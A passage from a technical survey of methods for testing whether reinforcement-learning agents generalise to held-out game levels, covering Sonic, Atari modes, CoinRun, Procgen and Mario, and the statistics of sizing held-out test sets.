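With K levels, a researcher can use leave-one-out cross-validation, training K agents that each hold out a different level. Every level then serves as both a training level and a held-out level, which helps when levels differ in difficulty. For any level k, the researcher can average the scores of the K − 1 agents that trained on it and subtract the score of the agent that didn't. Both numbers come from the same level, so differences in difficulty between levels can't explain the gap.

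An agent may do worse on a held-out level for a reason other than having memorised the training layouts. If level k is the only one with a swinging platform, an agent trained without level k has never practised on one. This will happen often when there are few levels.

The main drawback of holding out each level in turn is the amount of training required. The Sonic benchmark of Nichol and colleagues has 58 levels, and training one PPO agent on many of them together took hundreds of millions of timesteps. Holding out every level once would need 58 such runs, or 174 with three repeats of each.

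Withholding one group of levels at a time takes fewer training runs than withholding one level at a time. With ten groups, the Sonic levels would need ten runs, each training on about 52 levels and testing on the other six or so. Every level still gets a held-out score, but the scores will probably be a little lower because each agent has fewer levels to learn from. The grouping also affects what the test measures. Random groups usually leave similar levels in the training set, while withholding a whole Sonic zone also removes its artwork and special objects from training.

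*LatentGym* (2026) holds out whole games in rotation, which is a harder test than new levels. Its four games include hangman and word ladders. For each game, a language model trains on the other three and then plays the withheld one, over 100 test sequences. The original model, without this training, plays the same game for comparison. This comparison is useful whenever an agent has knowledge from earlier training, since that knowledge alone could explain a good score on the withheld game.

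Rotation evaluates a training method rather than a particular agent. If the researcher then trains a final agent on all K levels, no held-out level remains to test it. The K scores are also not independent, because any two of the agents share most of their training levels, and this makes sampling error harder to estimate.

### A fixed split of hand-made levels

A researcher with a few dozen levels can withhold several at once and train only one agent. Researchers who use the same split can compare their results. The General Video Game AI competition gave entrants two levels of each game and kept three hidden. Balla and colleagues report that even the best entries did no better than random play on the hidden levels.

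Balla and colleagues' own experiments show how much the choice of training levels can matter. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, avoids sea creatures and rescues divers, and bringing four divers to the surface together earns 1,000 points. A2C agents trained on levels 0 and 1 won 10 per cent of their games on level 4. Agents trained on levels 0 and 3 won every game on all five levels, including the three new ones, and their average score on level 4 was 5,333 instead of 411. Divers appear five times as often on level 3, so an agent is more likely to discover what they are worth. (One of the three training runs failed, and Balla and colleagues left it out of these averages.)

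A poor choice can also stop the agent from learning. In Zelda, level 1 has three types of enemy that move in different ways. Agents trained on levels 0 and 1 won almost no games, even on those two levels. Their failure on other levels is not evidence of memorisation, because they hadn't learned to win the levels they trained on.

Nichol and colleagues chose the Sonic split more carefully. They picked both the zones and the withheld acts at random, which gave 11 test levels and 47 training levels. The agent practised on each test level for a million timesteps, or about 18 hours of play at normal speed. Human players practised on the training levels for two hours and then played each test level for one hour. They averaged 7,438, more than twice the score of the best learning agent, the PPO agent with prior training.

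If agents can practise on the test levels, JERK, the script that ignores the screen, can also compete. JERK stores each sequence of actions up to the point where its reward was highest. It replays the best sequence about a quarter of the time at first, and all the time in the last quarter of the session. The game includes some randomness, so JERK keeps a running average of how well each sequence works. It beat the pretrained PPO agent on three of the 11 test levels: Hydrocity Act 1, Metropolis Act 3 and Star Light Act 3. On those levels, a good PPO score under these rules would be weak evidence of learned behaviour, because memorising a route works so well.

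Scores vary widely between levels, and a single level can shift the average considerably. The pretrained PPO agent scored 8,769 on Green Hill Act 2 and 1,250 on Hydrocity Act 1. Without Green Hill Act 2, its average would drop from 3,128 to about 2,564. Low scores on individual levels also need careful interpretation. The agent scored 2,409 on Lava Reef Act 1, a test level, but only 2,155 on Lava Reef Act 2, where it had trained. That zone is apparently hard for the agent whether or not it has trained on the layout.

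A fixed split also becomes less reliable as researchers reuse it. If they keep adjusting their methods and choosing the versions that score best on the same 11 levels, they gradually fit the methods to those levels, even though no agent trains on them beforehand. Keeping the levels hidden, as the competition did, slows this.

### A withheld game mode

Many Atari games have no separate levels to hold out, but they do have several modes, which players selected with a switch on the console. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) used these modes as the test instead in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*. The games' designers created the modes to entertain people, so the researchers could not have tailored them to a particular result, although they did choose which ones to use.

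Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN agents on the default mode for 50 million frames and scored them on other modes without further training. They also trained new agents from scratch on each of those modes, and measured how well an agent could do by always taking the same action. These are five of the nine variants they tested:

| Variant | Trained on default mode | Trained on this variant | Best single action |
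|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, some cars change speed | 15.8 | 29.9 | 7.5 |
| Freeway, more and faster traffic | 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 43.4 | 67.6 | 1.8 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 258.9 | 753.6 | 192.6 |
| HERO, starting at level 5 | 82.1 | 1,425.2 | 75.8 |

The clearest result is for Space Invaders. Agents trained on the version with moving shields scored 754, slightly more than the 699 that agents scored on the default mode after the same training. Moving shields therefore don't seem to make the game harder to learn, yet agents trained on the default mode lost almost two thirds of their score when tested with them. The transferred agents' score of 0.2 on Freeway with heavy traffic is much less informative, because even agents trained on that version did no better than an agent that always takes the same action.

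HERO is closest to a held-out level test. The player moves through a series of mazes, and agents trained on the default mode reached level 3 and sometimes level 4. Another mode starts at level 5, which these agents had never seen. Level 5 adds few new mechanics, so Farebrother and colleagues suspect that the agents had memorised trajectories. Memorisation is plausible, but level 5 is also harder, since agents trained from that level scored 1,425, compared with 9,034 for agents trained and tested on the default mode.

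Farebrother and colleagues also tested the Freeway agents repeatedly during training. On the modes with heavier traffic, scores rose at first and then fell as the agents kept training on the default mode. A single test at the end would have missed the early improvement.

Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022) extended this to all 72 variants of Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway in *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*. They trained agents on each variant for 200 million steps, using a successor of DQN, and expressed every transferred agent's score as a percentage of the score of agents trained on that variant. This makes variants of different difficulty easier to compare. The percentage can exceed 100, as it did on some timed versions of Breakout, where agents from the default game did better than agents trained on the timed version.

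Rusu and colleagues found that agents often transferred a useful amount of skill, but very unevenly. The effect of two changes together was also not the sum of their separate effects. If a mode makes the bombs faster and the invaders invisible, a low score doesn't show which change caused it. To find out, a researcher should start with modes that change one thing.

Even then, a mode usually changes the rules or what the player can see, while a new level changes the layout. An agent that depends on the shields staying still may have learned a good way to play every normal game of Space Invaders. Withheld modes are therefore better for testing how far a skill extends than for detecting memorised levels.

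### Fresh levels from a generator

A level generator takes the most work beforehand, because someone has to write a program that reliably builds playable levels. Justesen and colleagues' Zelda generator draws a maze, removes some of its walls, and places the key, the door and the enemies far from the player. At high difficulty, their generators can produce around 10²⁴ levels.

The generator can produce plenty of held-out levels of the same kind as the training levels. Nobody has to choose a representative level by hand, and if a set of test levels has been overused, new seeds can replace it. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) warns that reliable conclusions require a large number of new environments, which makes testing resource-intensive. Running those tests still usually takes far fewer resources than training another agent for every withheld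 level.

A generator can break the principle of unchanged optimality if its seed also sets something the agent can't observe, such as gravity. Its levels can also share a pattern, such as never having a river on the starting row in Frogs. Testing on held-out seeds won't show whether an agent depends on that pattern, because every level the generator builds will have it. If the game has hand-made levels, they are worth keeping as a second test. Justesen and colleagues trained agents to play Solarfox, a game about collecting gems, using only generated levels. The agents still scored between 22 and 44 on the five hand-made levels, where random play never scored above about 2.

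## How many training levels an agent needs: CoinRun, Procgen and Mario

Researchers with a level generator can change the number of training levels, keep everything else the same, and measure how the held-out score changes. They have done this with CoinRun, the other Procgen games and, in 2026, Super Mario Bros. Agents often needed thousands of training levels, far more than the 58 in the Sonic benchmark, before they played new levels about as well as familiar ones.

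### CoinRun

Cobbe and colleagues kept CoinRun simple so that existing algorithms could master it. The character starts at the far left, and the only reward is for the coin at the far right. An agent could do well by heading right, whether or not it had learned anything about coins. The 64 by 64 picture follows the character. Two small squares in the top left corner show the character's horizontal and vertical speed, which the agent could not otherwise tell from a single still picture. A very good player needs 50 to 500 steps to finish a level. With enough levels and training, PPO comes close to perfect play on all of them, so the game is not too hard for the algorithm.

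The main experiment used nine agents. Eight trained on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and the ninth got a new random seed for every episode. Each agent trained for 256 million steps and started every episode on a level picked at random from its set. Cobbe and colleagues then scored the agents with no further training, averaging each score over 10,000 episodes. They ran the experiment five times, with new training sets each time.

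All nine agents got the same amount of training, but on different numbers of levels. The ninth agent played about two million levels, nearly all of them only once. At that rate, the agent with 100 levels played each one roughly 20,000 times, and the agent with 16,000 levels played each one about 125 times.

Cobbe and colleagues repeated this with two networks. Nature-CNN is a three-layer convolutional network that is common in Atari research. The IMPALA network, which takes its name from the training algorithm it came with, has 15 layers. The scores below are percentages of episodes in which the agent took the coin, and each gap is the training score minus the held-out score:

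| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, held-out | Gap | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, held-out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 32.66 | 99.39 | 66.58 | 32.81 |
| 500 | 97.85 | 70.54 | 27.31 | 99.16 | 80.25 | 18.91 |
| 1,000 | 95.70 | 72.51 | 23.19 | 97.71 | 84.84 | 12.87 |
| 2,000 | 92.65 | 75.60 | 17.05 | 97.82 | 90.92 | 6.90 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 11.83 | 97.70 | 95.87 | 1.83 |
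| 8,000 | 88.94 | 84.02 | 4.92 | 98.13 | 97.29 | 0.84 |
| 12,000 | 89.11 | 86.41 | 2.70 | 98.14 | 97.51 | 0.63 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 1.66 | 98.04 | 97.77 | 0.27 |
| Unlimited | 90.87 | 90.04 | 0.83 | 98.11 | 98.29 | −0.18 |

With 100 training levels, both networks finished more than 99 per cent of their episodes on familiar levels but only about two thirds on new ones, and the better network had no advantage on the new levels. With 500 training levels, its held-out score was almost ten points higher than Nature-CNN's. With 4,000, the gap between its training and held-out scores had nearly gone, while Nature-CNN's gap was still about 12 points. With 16,000, the better network's remaining gap of 0.27 points was smaller than the standard deviation of the held-out score between runs, which was 0.68 points.

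IMPALA's gap narrowed almost entirely because it played better on new levels, as its training score hardly moved. When the number of training levels rose from 100 to 16,000, Nature-CNN gained 21 points on held-out levels but lost 10 on training levels, so about a third of the reduction in its gap came from doing worse on the levels it had practised.

When the supply of levels is unlimited, every training episode takes place on a new level, so the training score is close to a held-out score. Researchers can use it instead of running a separate test. Cobbe and colleagues warn that the substitute is imperfect, because well-chosen settings may help an agent learn faster from unlimited levels without helping it generalise from a fixed set.

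### Two companion games

Cobbe and colleagues also tested two harder games. In CoinRun-Platforms, several coins lie scattered across a larger level, and the agent has to explore and sometimes retrace its steps. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting all of them earns 9 more. In RandomMazes, the agent has to find the goal in a maze between 3 and 25 squares wide, but sees only the 9 by 9 patch around it. Since both games require memory, the agents used the IMPALA network followed by a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. CoinRun-Platforms agents trained for two billion steps and RandomMazes agents for 256 million. These are some of the results:

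| Game | Training levels | Training score | Held-out score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun-Platforms | 100 | 14.04 | 2.22 | 11.82 |
| CoinRun-Platforms | 1,600 | 10.36 | 8.91 | 1.45 |
| CoinRun-Platforms | 25,600 | 12.23 | 12.21 | 0.02 |
| CoinRun-Platforms | 409,600 | 15.15 | 15.18 | −0.03 |
| CoinRun-Platforms | Unlimited | 15.96 | 15.89 | 0.07 |
| RandomMazes | 1,000 | 92.09 | 68.13 | 23.96 |
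| RandomMazes | 16,000 | 99.19 | 87.49 | 11.70 |
| RandomMazes | 64,000 | 98.64 | 97.71 | 0.93 |
| RandomMazes | 128,000 | 99.06 | 99.10 | −0.04 |

Training on 16,000 levels left a gap of almost 12 points in RandomMazes but nearly closed the gap in CoinRun. It isn't clear how much of this difference comes from the mazes and how much from the recurrent network, which the CoinRun agents did not have. Cobbe and colleagues wonder whether a different kind of memory would generalise better.

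The CoinRun-Platforms results show that an agent can benefit from more training levels even after the gap has closed. The gap had vanished by 25,600 levels, but the held-out score was another 30 per cent higher with unlimited levels. With unlimited levels, the agent also kept improving until about six billion steps, when it levelled off at a mean of 20 points per level.

### Procgen's sixteen games

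Results from CoinRun might not hold for other kinds of game, so Cobbe and colleagues built Procgen, a set of 16 games with CoinRun as the first. In Leaper, the player crosses a road and then a river, as in Frogger. In Heist, the player collects coloured keys to reach a gem behind locks, and in BigFish the player eats smaller fish until it is the biggest. The generator determines details such as each level's layout, its artwork and when enemies appear. Every game gives the agent a 64 by 64 picture and the same number of actions, 15, though some do nothing in some games, so one network design and one set of training settings can work for all 16.

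Procgen has a hard and an easy setting, each with its own recommended test. On hard, the agent trains on 500 levels for 200 million steps, which takes about 24 hours of GPU time per game. On easy, it trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps, which takes about three hours. The agent then plays new levels from the same setting, without further training. Levels vary a lot in difficulty in both settings.

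Cobbe and colleagues first tried training sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels. In almost every game, agents strongly overfitted to the small sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the suite, reports that agents needed 500 to 1,000 levels before they could generalise to new ones. Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 levels for the hard test, the bottom of that range, because they wanted a training set near the point where generalisation begins. A large gap on the standard test is therefore normal and doesn't mean that an agent is unusually prone to memorising.

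### Keeping training and test seeds apart

The Procgen software has one setting for the starting seed and another for the number of levels. OpenAI's published training code uses 500 levels. With the default starting seed of 0, these are seeds 0 to 499, and starting at seed 1,000 gives a different set of 500. The code can also train and test at the same time, with some of its parallel workers playing only test levels.

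The standard test does not exclude the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues test on the full distribution of levels, so any seed can come up, including the 500 from training. The organisers of a Procgen competition told an entrant they would do the same, by setting the number of levels to 0, which removes the limit. The overlap hardly matters, because if there are billions of seeds, as in the original CoinRun, fewer than one test episode in a million would use a training level.

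The overlap matters a great deal if the researcher limits the number of test levels but forgets to change the starting seed. If the test set is 100 levels starting from seed 0, the agent will have trained on all of them. A strictly separate test set should start above the highest training seed. Training and testing should also use the same difficulty setting, or the gap will partly reflect the difference between easy and hard levels.

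Readers of published results also need to check the level seeds. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) reports an "evaluation return" for all 16 games, measured in separate episodes with learning switched off, but on the same 200 levels the agents had trained on. The paper labels the levels clearly, and the scores are a reasonable way to compare how well algorithms learn, but they are not evidence of how the agents would perform on new levels.

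### Why training scores can rise with more levels

In supervised learning, a larger training set is usually harder to fit, so the training score tends to fall as the set grows. In many Procgen games, the training score instead begins to rise once the set passes a certain size. This also happened in CoinRun-Platforms, where the training score fell from 14.04 with 100 levels to 10.36 with 1,600, then rose to 15.96 with unlimited levels.

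Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. A generator produces easy and difficult levels, and an agent can use what it learns on the easy ones to make progress on the difficult ones. In a large maze, for example, an agent that moves at random may never find the goal and so never receive a reward to learn from. In a maze three squares wide, it will find the goal quickly. If it learns to follow corridors there, it has a better chance in a slightly larger maze. A larger training set has more of these intermediate levels, but they help only if the agent learns something that works on more than one level.

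An experiment with single levels supports this explanation. For eight of the games, Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO on only one level, chosen because a random agent would almost never find any reward on it. After 200 million steps the mean return was zero in all eight games. Levels this hard are an extreme case, but PPO can learn the same games when it has many levels, so a lack of variety can stop an agent from learning even the levels it trains on.

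### Small gaps between poor scores

Some Procgen games show a small gap with 500 training levels only because the agent plays badly on both sets. To put scores from different games on one scale, Cobbe and colleagues use a normalised return:

normalised return = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

Here R is the agent's mean return, and R_max is the best achievable return, or an estimate of it. R_min is the return of an agent trained with the screen blanked out, which shows how much reward an agent can get without seeing anything.

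On Heist's hard setting, R_min is 2 and R_max is 10. Suppose an agent averages 3.0 on its training levels and 2.6 on held-out ones. The gap is only 0.4 points, but the normalised returns are 0.125 and 0.075, so the agent has barely learned to play.

In Procgen's hard version of CoinRun, R_min is 5 and the coin is worth 10, so an agent that sees nothing still takes the coin about half the time. Procgen's version differs somewhat from the original, but if a blind agent does about as well in both, the original agents that trained on 100 levels and took the coin in 67 per cent of new ones had achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over blind play.

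### Changes that narrow the gap

Cobbe and colleagues tested several remedies for overfitting on CoinRun, many of them borrowed from supervised learning, using the IMPALA network and 500 training levels. An L2 penalty, which discourages large weights in the network, noticeably reduced the gap between training and held-out scores. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, helped less. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, also improved held-out scores, as did data augmentation, which here meant covering random rectangles of the picture with random colours.

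An agent trained with the L2 penalty, batch normalisation and augmentation together did only slightly better than agents trained with one of them. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the three may address similar causes of poor generalisation.

Randomness during training helped more than any of these, although the agents trained this way ran for 512 million steps, twice as long as most of the others. In one version, the game sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one. In the other, the agent received a larger bonus for keeping its own choices varied. The two versions had similar effects. Adding the other remedies to either one brought little further benefit, and Cobbe and colleagues could not identify why.

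This does not necessarily contradict the maze experiments of Zhang and colleagues, where randomness during training did not prevent memorisation. Their random-reward mazes left the agent nothing to learn except the individual mazes. CoinRun has a general way to play, and randomness could well favour learning it over memorising routes, without making memorisation impossible.

Larger networks also helped. On CoinRun, a version of IMPALA with more layers and twice as many pattern detectors per layer did better still, though returns diminished beyond that size. On Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues multiplied the number of pattern detectors by two and by four, which multiplies the number of weights by about four and 16. Learning speed and held-out scores both improved significantly, while Nature-CNN almost completely failed to learn.

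The arrangement of the network can matter as much as its size. The standard IMPALA network feeds a final layer the response of every pattern detector at every position on the screen. In a double-width version, that layer holds 73 per cent of the weights. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) replaced the separate positions with one average per detector, which reduced the double-width network from 1.44 million weights to 0.41 million. Across all 16 Procgen games, the largest Impoola network scored 17 per cent higher on held-out levels than the standard design, with 35 per cent fewer weights.

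Balla and colleagues' GAP agents used the same averaging, with mixed results on the few levels of Aliens. The Procgen result is much stronger evidence because it covers 16 games with five training runs in each. The gains were largest in games where the view does not follow the character. Trumpp and colleagues think this may be because averaging makes the network less sensitive to where on the screen an object appears. On the easy setting, the standard network was slightly behind on training levels and further behind on new ones, as one would expect if it had tied more of what it learned to particular positions.

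### Which training levels the agent plays most

Most of these experiments pick training levels uniformly at random. In *How the Level Sampling Process Impacts Zero-Shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Garcin, Guo and colleagues investigated whether an agent generalises better if it plays some levels more often than others.

They start from the idea that an agent can use what it has memorised about a level only if it can tell which level it is in. In their example, an agent learns to take a shortcut in one training maze, which it recognises from the opening view. In a new maze with the same opening view but no shortcut, the agent still tries to take the shortcut.

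The amount that the policy reveals about the identity of the level is called mutual information. Building on earlier work, Garcin and colleagues use it to set an upper limit on the gap:

Gap(π) ≤ √(2D² × MI / N)

N is the number of training levels, MI is the mutual information between the policy and the identities of those levels, and D is a number large enough that the expected return always lies between −D/2 and D/2. If MI stays the same, quadrupling N halves the limit. If the policy contains no information about the levels' identities, the limit is zero. Neither the gap nor the limit measures how good the agent is. Garcin and colleagues point out that destroying all the information in the training data would reduce the limit to zero and make the agent equally bad on every level.

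One study compared ways of choosing levels on Procgen's easy setting, with PPO and 200 training levels. Choosing levels to keep the mutual information low reduced the gap between training and held-out scores more than any other method, but it lowered the training score so much that the agents gained nothing overall. Prioritising levels where the agent's value estimate was least accurate worked better, raising the training score slightly and the held-out score by more.

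As Raileanu and Fergus argued, a very accurate value estimate can be a sign that the network has recognised the level. Playing such levels less often reduces training where the agent has begun to overfit. Across the games and sampling methods, higher mutual information went with a larger gap. That is only a correlation, but changing how levels were chosen improved results, which is more direct evidence.

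Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar measure to PPO agents with separate policy and value networks. The policy network held 20 per cent less information about which training level the agent was in than a shared network did, and the value network held 35 per cent more. This fits Raileanu and Fergus's finding that the separate value network still encoded a level's length while the policy did well on new levels.

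### Extra levels of the wrong kind

If a researcher has only a few hundred levels, a program can generate more during training. Garcin and colleagues tested this in 2023 in a simple grid game where the agent sees only the squares next to it and has to find a hidden goal. Moss is usually near the goal and lava is usually further away, so a good agent explores mossy areas first. The agents started with 512 levels that followed this pattern.

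Several existing methods generate new levels without regard to the pattern, so in many of their levels moss does not help an agent find the goal. Agents trained with these methods often did well on the kinds of level the methods generated, but poorly on held-out levels of the original kind. Their generalisation gap was small because they also did poorly on the original 512 levels.

Garcin and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, the over-generalisation gap. It is the agent's mean return on the levels it practised, weighted by how often it played each one, minus its mean return on the original training levels. A high value suggests that the agent has learned a different task by playing the extra levels.

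The paper's own method, SSED, uses a network that learns what the original levels look like and produces similar ones. Its agents earned 1.25 times the return of the next best method on held-out levels, and solved more than twice as many levels when the layouts were nine times larger. These results come from one small game and three training runs, so the exact ratios may not carry over. But the failure of the other methods is a warning that adding generated levels may not close the gap between training and held-out performance.

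### Recent held-out results on Procgen

Researchers still use Procgen, and the 200-level test remains far from solved. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, from August 2026, reports a mean normalised return of 0.40 on held-out levels for its new method, against 0.33 for PPO. Averaging only the middle half of the scores, which reduces the influence of extreme results, gives 0.39 against 0.27. The largest gains came in games with frequent rewards, including BigFish, Dodgeball and StarPilot, while Chaser, Heist and Maze remained difficult. The paper compares its method only with the PPO results from the original Procgen work, so better methods may exist.

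The methods are hard to compare because researchers change the test. Trumpp and colleagues used 1,000 levels and 100 million steps on the hard setting, twice the levels and half the steps that Cobbe and colleagues used. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) kept the 500 levels but used only eight games and 50 million steps. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) covers seven games, and its agents learn from recorded play inside a learned simulation of each game. On held-out levels, they beat other agents that learn from recorded play, but comparing them with ordinary PPO agents would not be fair. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) used the usual 200 levels and found a significant improvement from a network that learns to ignore unnecessary relations between parts of the picture.

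*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) describes Maze and Heist as the hardest Procgen games for generalisation, where until recently most methods had barely beaten a random walk. Its agents learn by copying demonstrations instead of from reward. Some copied ordinary experts, and others copied "blindfolded" experts, who had part of the information about the task hidden from them. Both groups came close to the maximum score on their Maze training levels. On new mazes, the agents that copied ordinary experts got slightly worse with further training, while those that copied blindfolded experts kept improving.

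All these scores come from fairly small networks that learned each game from a few hundred levels, so they don't measure how well AI in general can play such games.

### Super Mario Bros. with up to 50,000 levels

Programs that search ahead in a fast copy of the game have long played Super Mario Bros. well, but most games don't come with such a copy. In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) asked whether an agent that reacts to the game without searching ahead could win levels it had never seen. They trained PPO agents on sets of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 generated levels, then tested them on 1,000 others.

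They trained three types of agent with different rewards. Each received 1 point for every new 16-tile stretch of the level and 5 points for finishing. The runner received nothing else. The killer also received 2.5 points for each enemy it killed, up to a limit in each stretch, and the collector received 2.5 points for each coin, mushroom or fire flower. These are the percentages of test levels that each type won:

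| Agent | 100 levels | 1,000 levels | 10,000 levels | 50,000 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | 9.1 | 46.2 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
| Killer | 22.2 | 54.0 | 82.3 | 68.0 |
| Collector | 20.2 | 53.5 | 75.1 | 85.5 |

An agent was counted as winning a level if it reached the goal in at least one of ten attempts, so the percentages overstate how often it would finish a new level on a single try. Every agent had ten attempts, so comparing the training sets is still informative. For all three types, going from 100 to 10,000 levels made a very large difference.

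Beyond 10,000 levels, the reward seems to have mattered more for the runner than the number of levels. Increasing the number from 10,000 to 50,000 improved the runner's result by less than two points, while the killer was 19 points ahead of the runner with 10,000 levels. Rewards for coins and enemies may have given the other agents more to learn from along the way, although Arimura and colleagues did not test this.

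We cannot tell from these results how much the agents memorised, because Arimura and colleagues report no scores on the training levels to compare with the test scores. They used only test levels with more than ten coins and more than ten enemies, so that the killer and the collector had enough to do, but did not filter the training levels in the same way. They also varied the number of levels without measuring how different the levels were, so 50,000 levels may not offer five times the variety of 10,000.

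The killer's drop from 82.3 to 68.0 per cent is the most surprising result. Arimura and colleagues suggest that the fixed amount of training may be responsible. All the agents trained for the same total number of steps, so with 50,000 levels they played each one less often. Fighting enemies is also riskier than running past them and may take more practice. That is plausible, but CoinRun agents also had a fixed number of steps, and they did best on new levels when they saw almost every training level only once. Training the killer for longer on the same 50,000 levels would directly test the explanation.

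## How many held-out levels the test needs

Arimura and colleagues scored their Mario agents on 1,000 held-out levels. A researcher with only a few hand-made levels may hold out one and let the agent play it hundreds of times. That gives a precise score for that level, but it is poor evidence of how the agent would do on any other.

### More levels or more episodes

Suppose a researcher picks L held-out levels at random and the agent plays m episodes on each. The score in episode j on level i has three parts:

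score = μ + bᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the agent's mean score over all levels of this kind, which is what the researcher wants to know. The term bᵢ is the difference between the agent's mean score on level i and μ, and eᵢⱼ is the chance variation in a single episode. Let B be the variance of bᵢ across levels, and W the average variance of eᵢⱼ within a level.

The mean over all the episodes is μ, plus the average of L level effects, plus the average luck of L × m episodes. An average of n independent quantities has 1/n of the variance of one of them, so

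variance of the mean score = B/L + W/(L × m)

Extra episodes increase m, which appears only in the second term. With one level and a million episodes, the second term is practically zero, but the first is still B. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same formula for language models, with questions in place of levels and repeated answers in place of episodes. Miller points out that further repeats hardly help once W/m is much smaller than B.

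The square root of this variance is the standard error, roughly how far the measured score tends to be from μ. The table gives it for two hypothetical agents, with 1,000 episodes divided between levels in four ways. Both agents have an average success rate of two thirds. One always solves some levels and never solves the rest. The other's chance of success varies from level to level, spread evenly between one third and one.

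| Levels | Episodes on each | Standard error, always or never | Standard error, chances from 1/3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.15 | 0.062 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.047 | 0.024 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

If a generator supplies the levels and the number of episodes is fixed, it is best to play each episode on a new level. Playing several episodes per level still helps to show which levels the agent fails, or to estimate B and W separately.

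The always-or-never agent is realistic. If the game has no randomness and the agent always takes its most probable action, every attempt at a level is identical, so a second episode adds no information. Miller warns against the equivalent for language models, which is making the model always give its most probable answer to reduce noise. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly across questions between one third and one. Always giving the most probable answer multiplies the variance between questions by five and changes the average score from 2/3 to 3/4.

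### Passing one level and passing eight

In CoinRun, IMPALA agents trained on 100 levels collected the coin in 66.6 per cent of episodes on new levels, and those trained on unlimited levels did so in 98.3 per cent. If the test were a single attempt at one random new level, an agent trained on 100 levels would pass about two times in three, so a pass would do little to distinguish it from one trained on unlimited levels.

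Eight levels distinguish the two agents much better. If the levels are independent and each agent gets one attempt at each, the weaker agent passes all eight with probability 0.666⁸, or about 4 per cent, and the stronger agent with probability 0.983⁸, or about 87 per cent.

A failure is more informative than a pass. The stronger agent is 1.5 times as likely as the weaker one to pass a random level, but the weaker one is about 20 times as likely to fail it. Eight straight passes favour the stronger agent by about 23 to 1, so a single failure is nearly as strong evidence in the other direction.

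The same arithmetic gives the number of levels needed to support a particular claim. An agent that solves 90 per cent of levels passes 29 in a row slightly less than 5 per cent of the time, so 29 straight passes rule out a success rate of 90 per cent or lower by the usual 5 per cent standard. A single pass rules out only rates below 5 per cent. Ruling out 95 per cent takes 59 straight passes, and ruling out 98 per cent takes 149.

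These numbers assume one attempt per level. If an agent gets ten attempts and needs to succeed only once, as in the Mario study, a 20 per cent chance of success on each attempt gives it an 89 per cent chance of passing the level.

### Levels that resemble each other

Hand-made levels are often not independent. An agent that struggles with one act of a Sonic zone, for example, may well struggle with the next. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the cost of such similarity in language-model tests. The textbook rule is that if the items come in groups of V, the standard error grows by a factor of

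√(1 + (V − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the share of the variance that lies between groups.

One of Qiu's tests consists of arithmetic problems generated from templates. The score's standard deviation across random selections of problems was 2.65 percentage points with 100 problems from 100 different templates, and 9.24 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. Here ρ was about 0.74, so by the textbook rule the 100 problems from ten templates were equivalent to only about 13 independent ones. Even that figure was too high, because on questions kept out of the estimate the standard deviation grew by a factor of 3.52, while the rule predicted 2.77. Qiu attributes the difference to the small pool of templates, which made the scores from 100 templates vary less than the rule assumes.

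In another test, made of programming tasks from 12 software repositories, ρ was only about 0.04. A researcher has to measure where a game's levels fall between these two cases, for instance from the scores of earlier agents on the same levels.

A small supply of levels reduces the variance if the claim concerns only those levels. Suppose there are N levels outside the training set and the researcher tests L of them at random. The first term of the variance is then (B/L) × (1 − L/N), which is zero once the agent has played all N. For a claim about levels that nobody has designed yet, the term remains B/L.

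### Training runs, training levels and test levels

The formula describes only one trained agent. A claim about a training method also has to account for variation from chance in training, such as the network's random initial weights, and from the choice of training levels.

*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents with memory in small grid worlds, separates differences between training runs from differences between maps. It also allows for maps that suit some runs better than others. If S runs all play the same L levels, with m episodes on each, the variance of the overall mean under such a model is

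R/S + B/L + I/(S × L) + W/(S × L × m)

R is the variance between runs, and B now covers only the difficulty that all runs share. I is the variance from levels that are unusually hard for some runs but not for others. Only more test levels can reduce B/L, and only more training runs can reduce R/S.

The choice of training levels adds another source of variation, which shrinks only if the researcher draws several training sets. In the main CoinRun experiment, Cobbe and colleagues drew new training sets for each of the five repeats. With 100 training levels, the held-out scores had a standard deviation of 1.91 percentage points between repeats. Each score averages 10,000 episodes, nearly all on different levels, so sampling test episodes would alone produce a standard deviation of only about 0.47 points. Most of the rest must come from the training run and the training set, but their effects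 can't be separated because both changed together. With unlimited training levels, the standard deviation was 0.16 points, and test sampling alone would produce about 0.13.

When Cobbe and colleagues compared remedies for overfitting, they used the same 500 training levels in every repeat. Their error bars therefore don't include the variation that comes from the choice of training levels. A researcher could separate this from the variation between training runs by drawing five training sets and training three agents on each.

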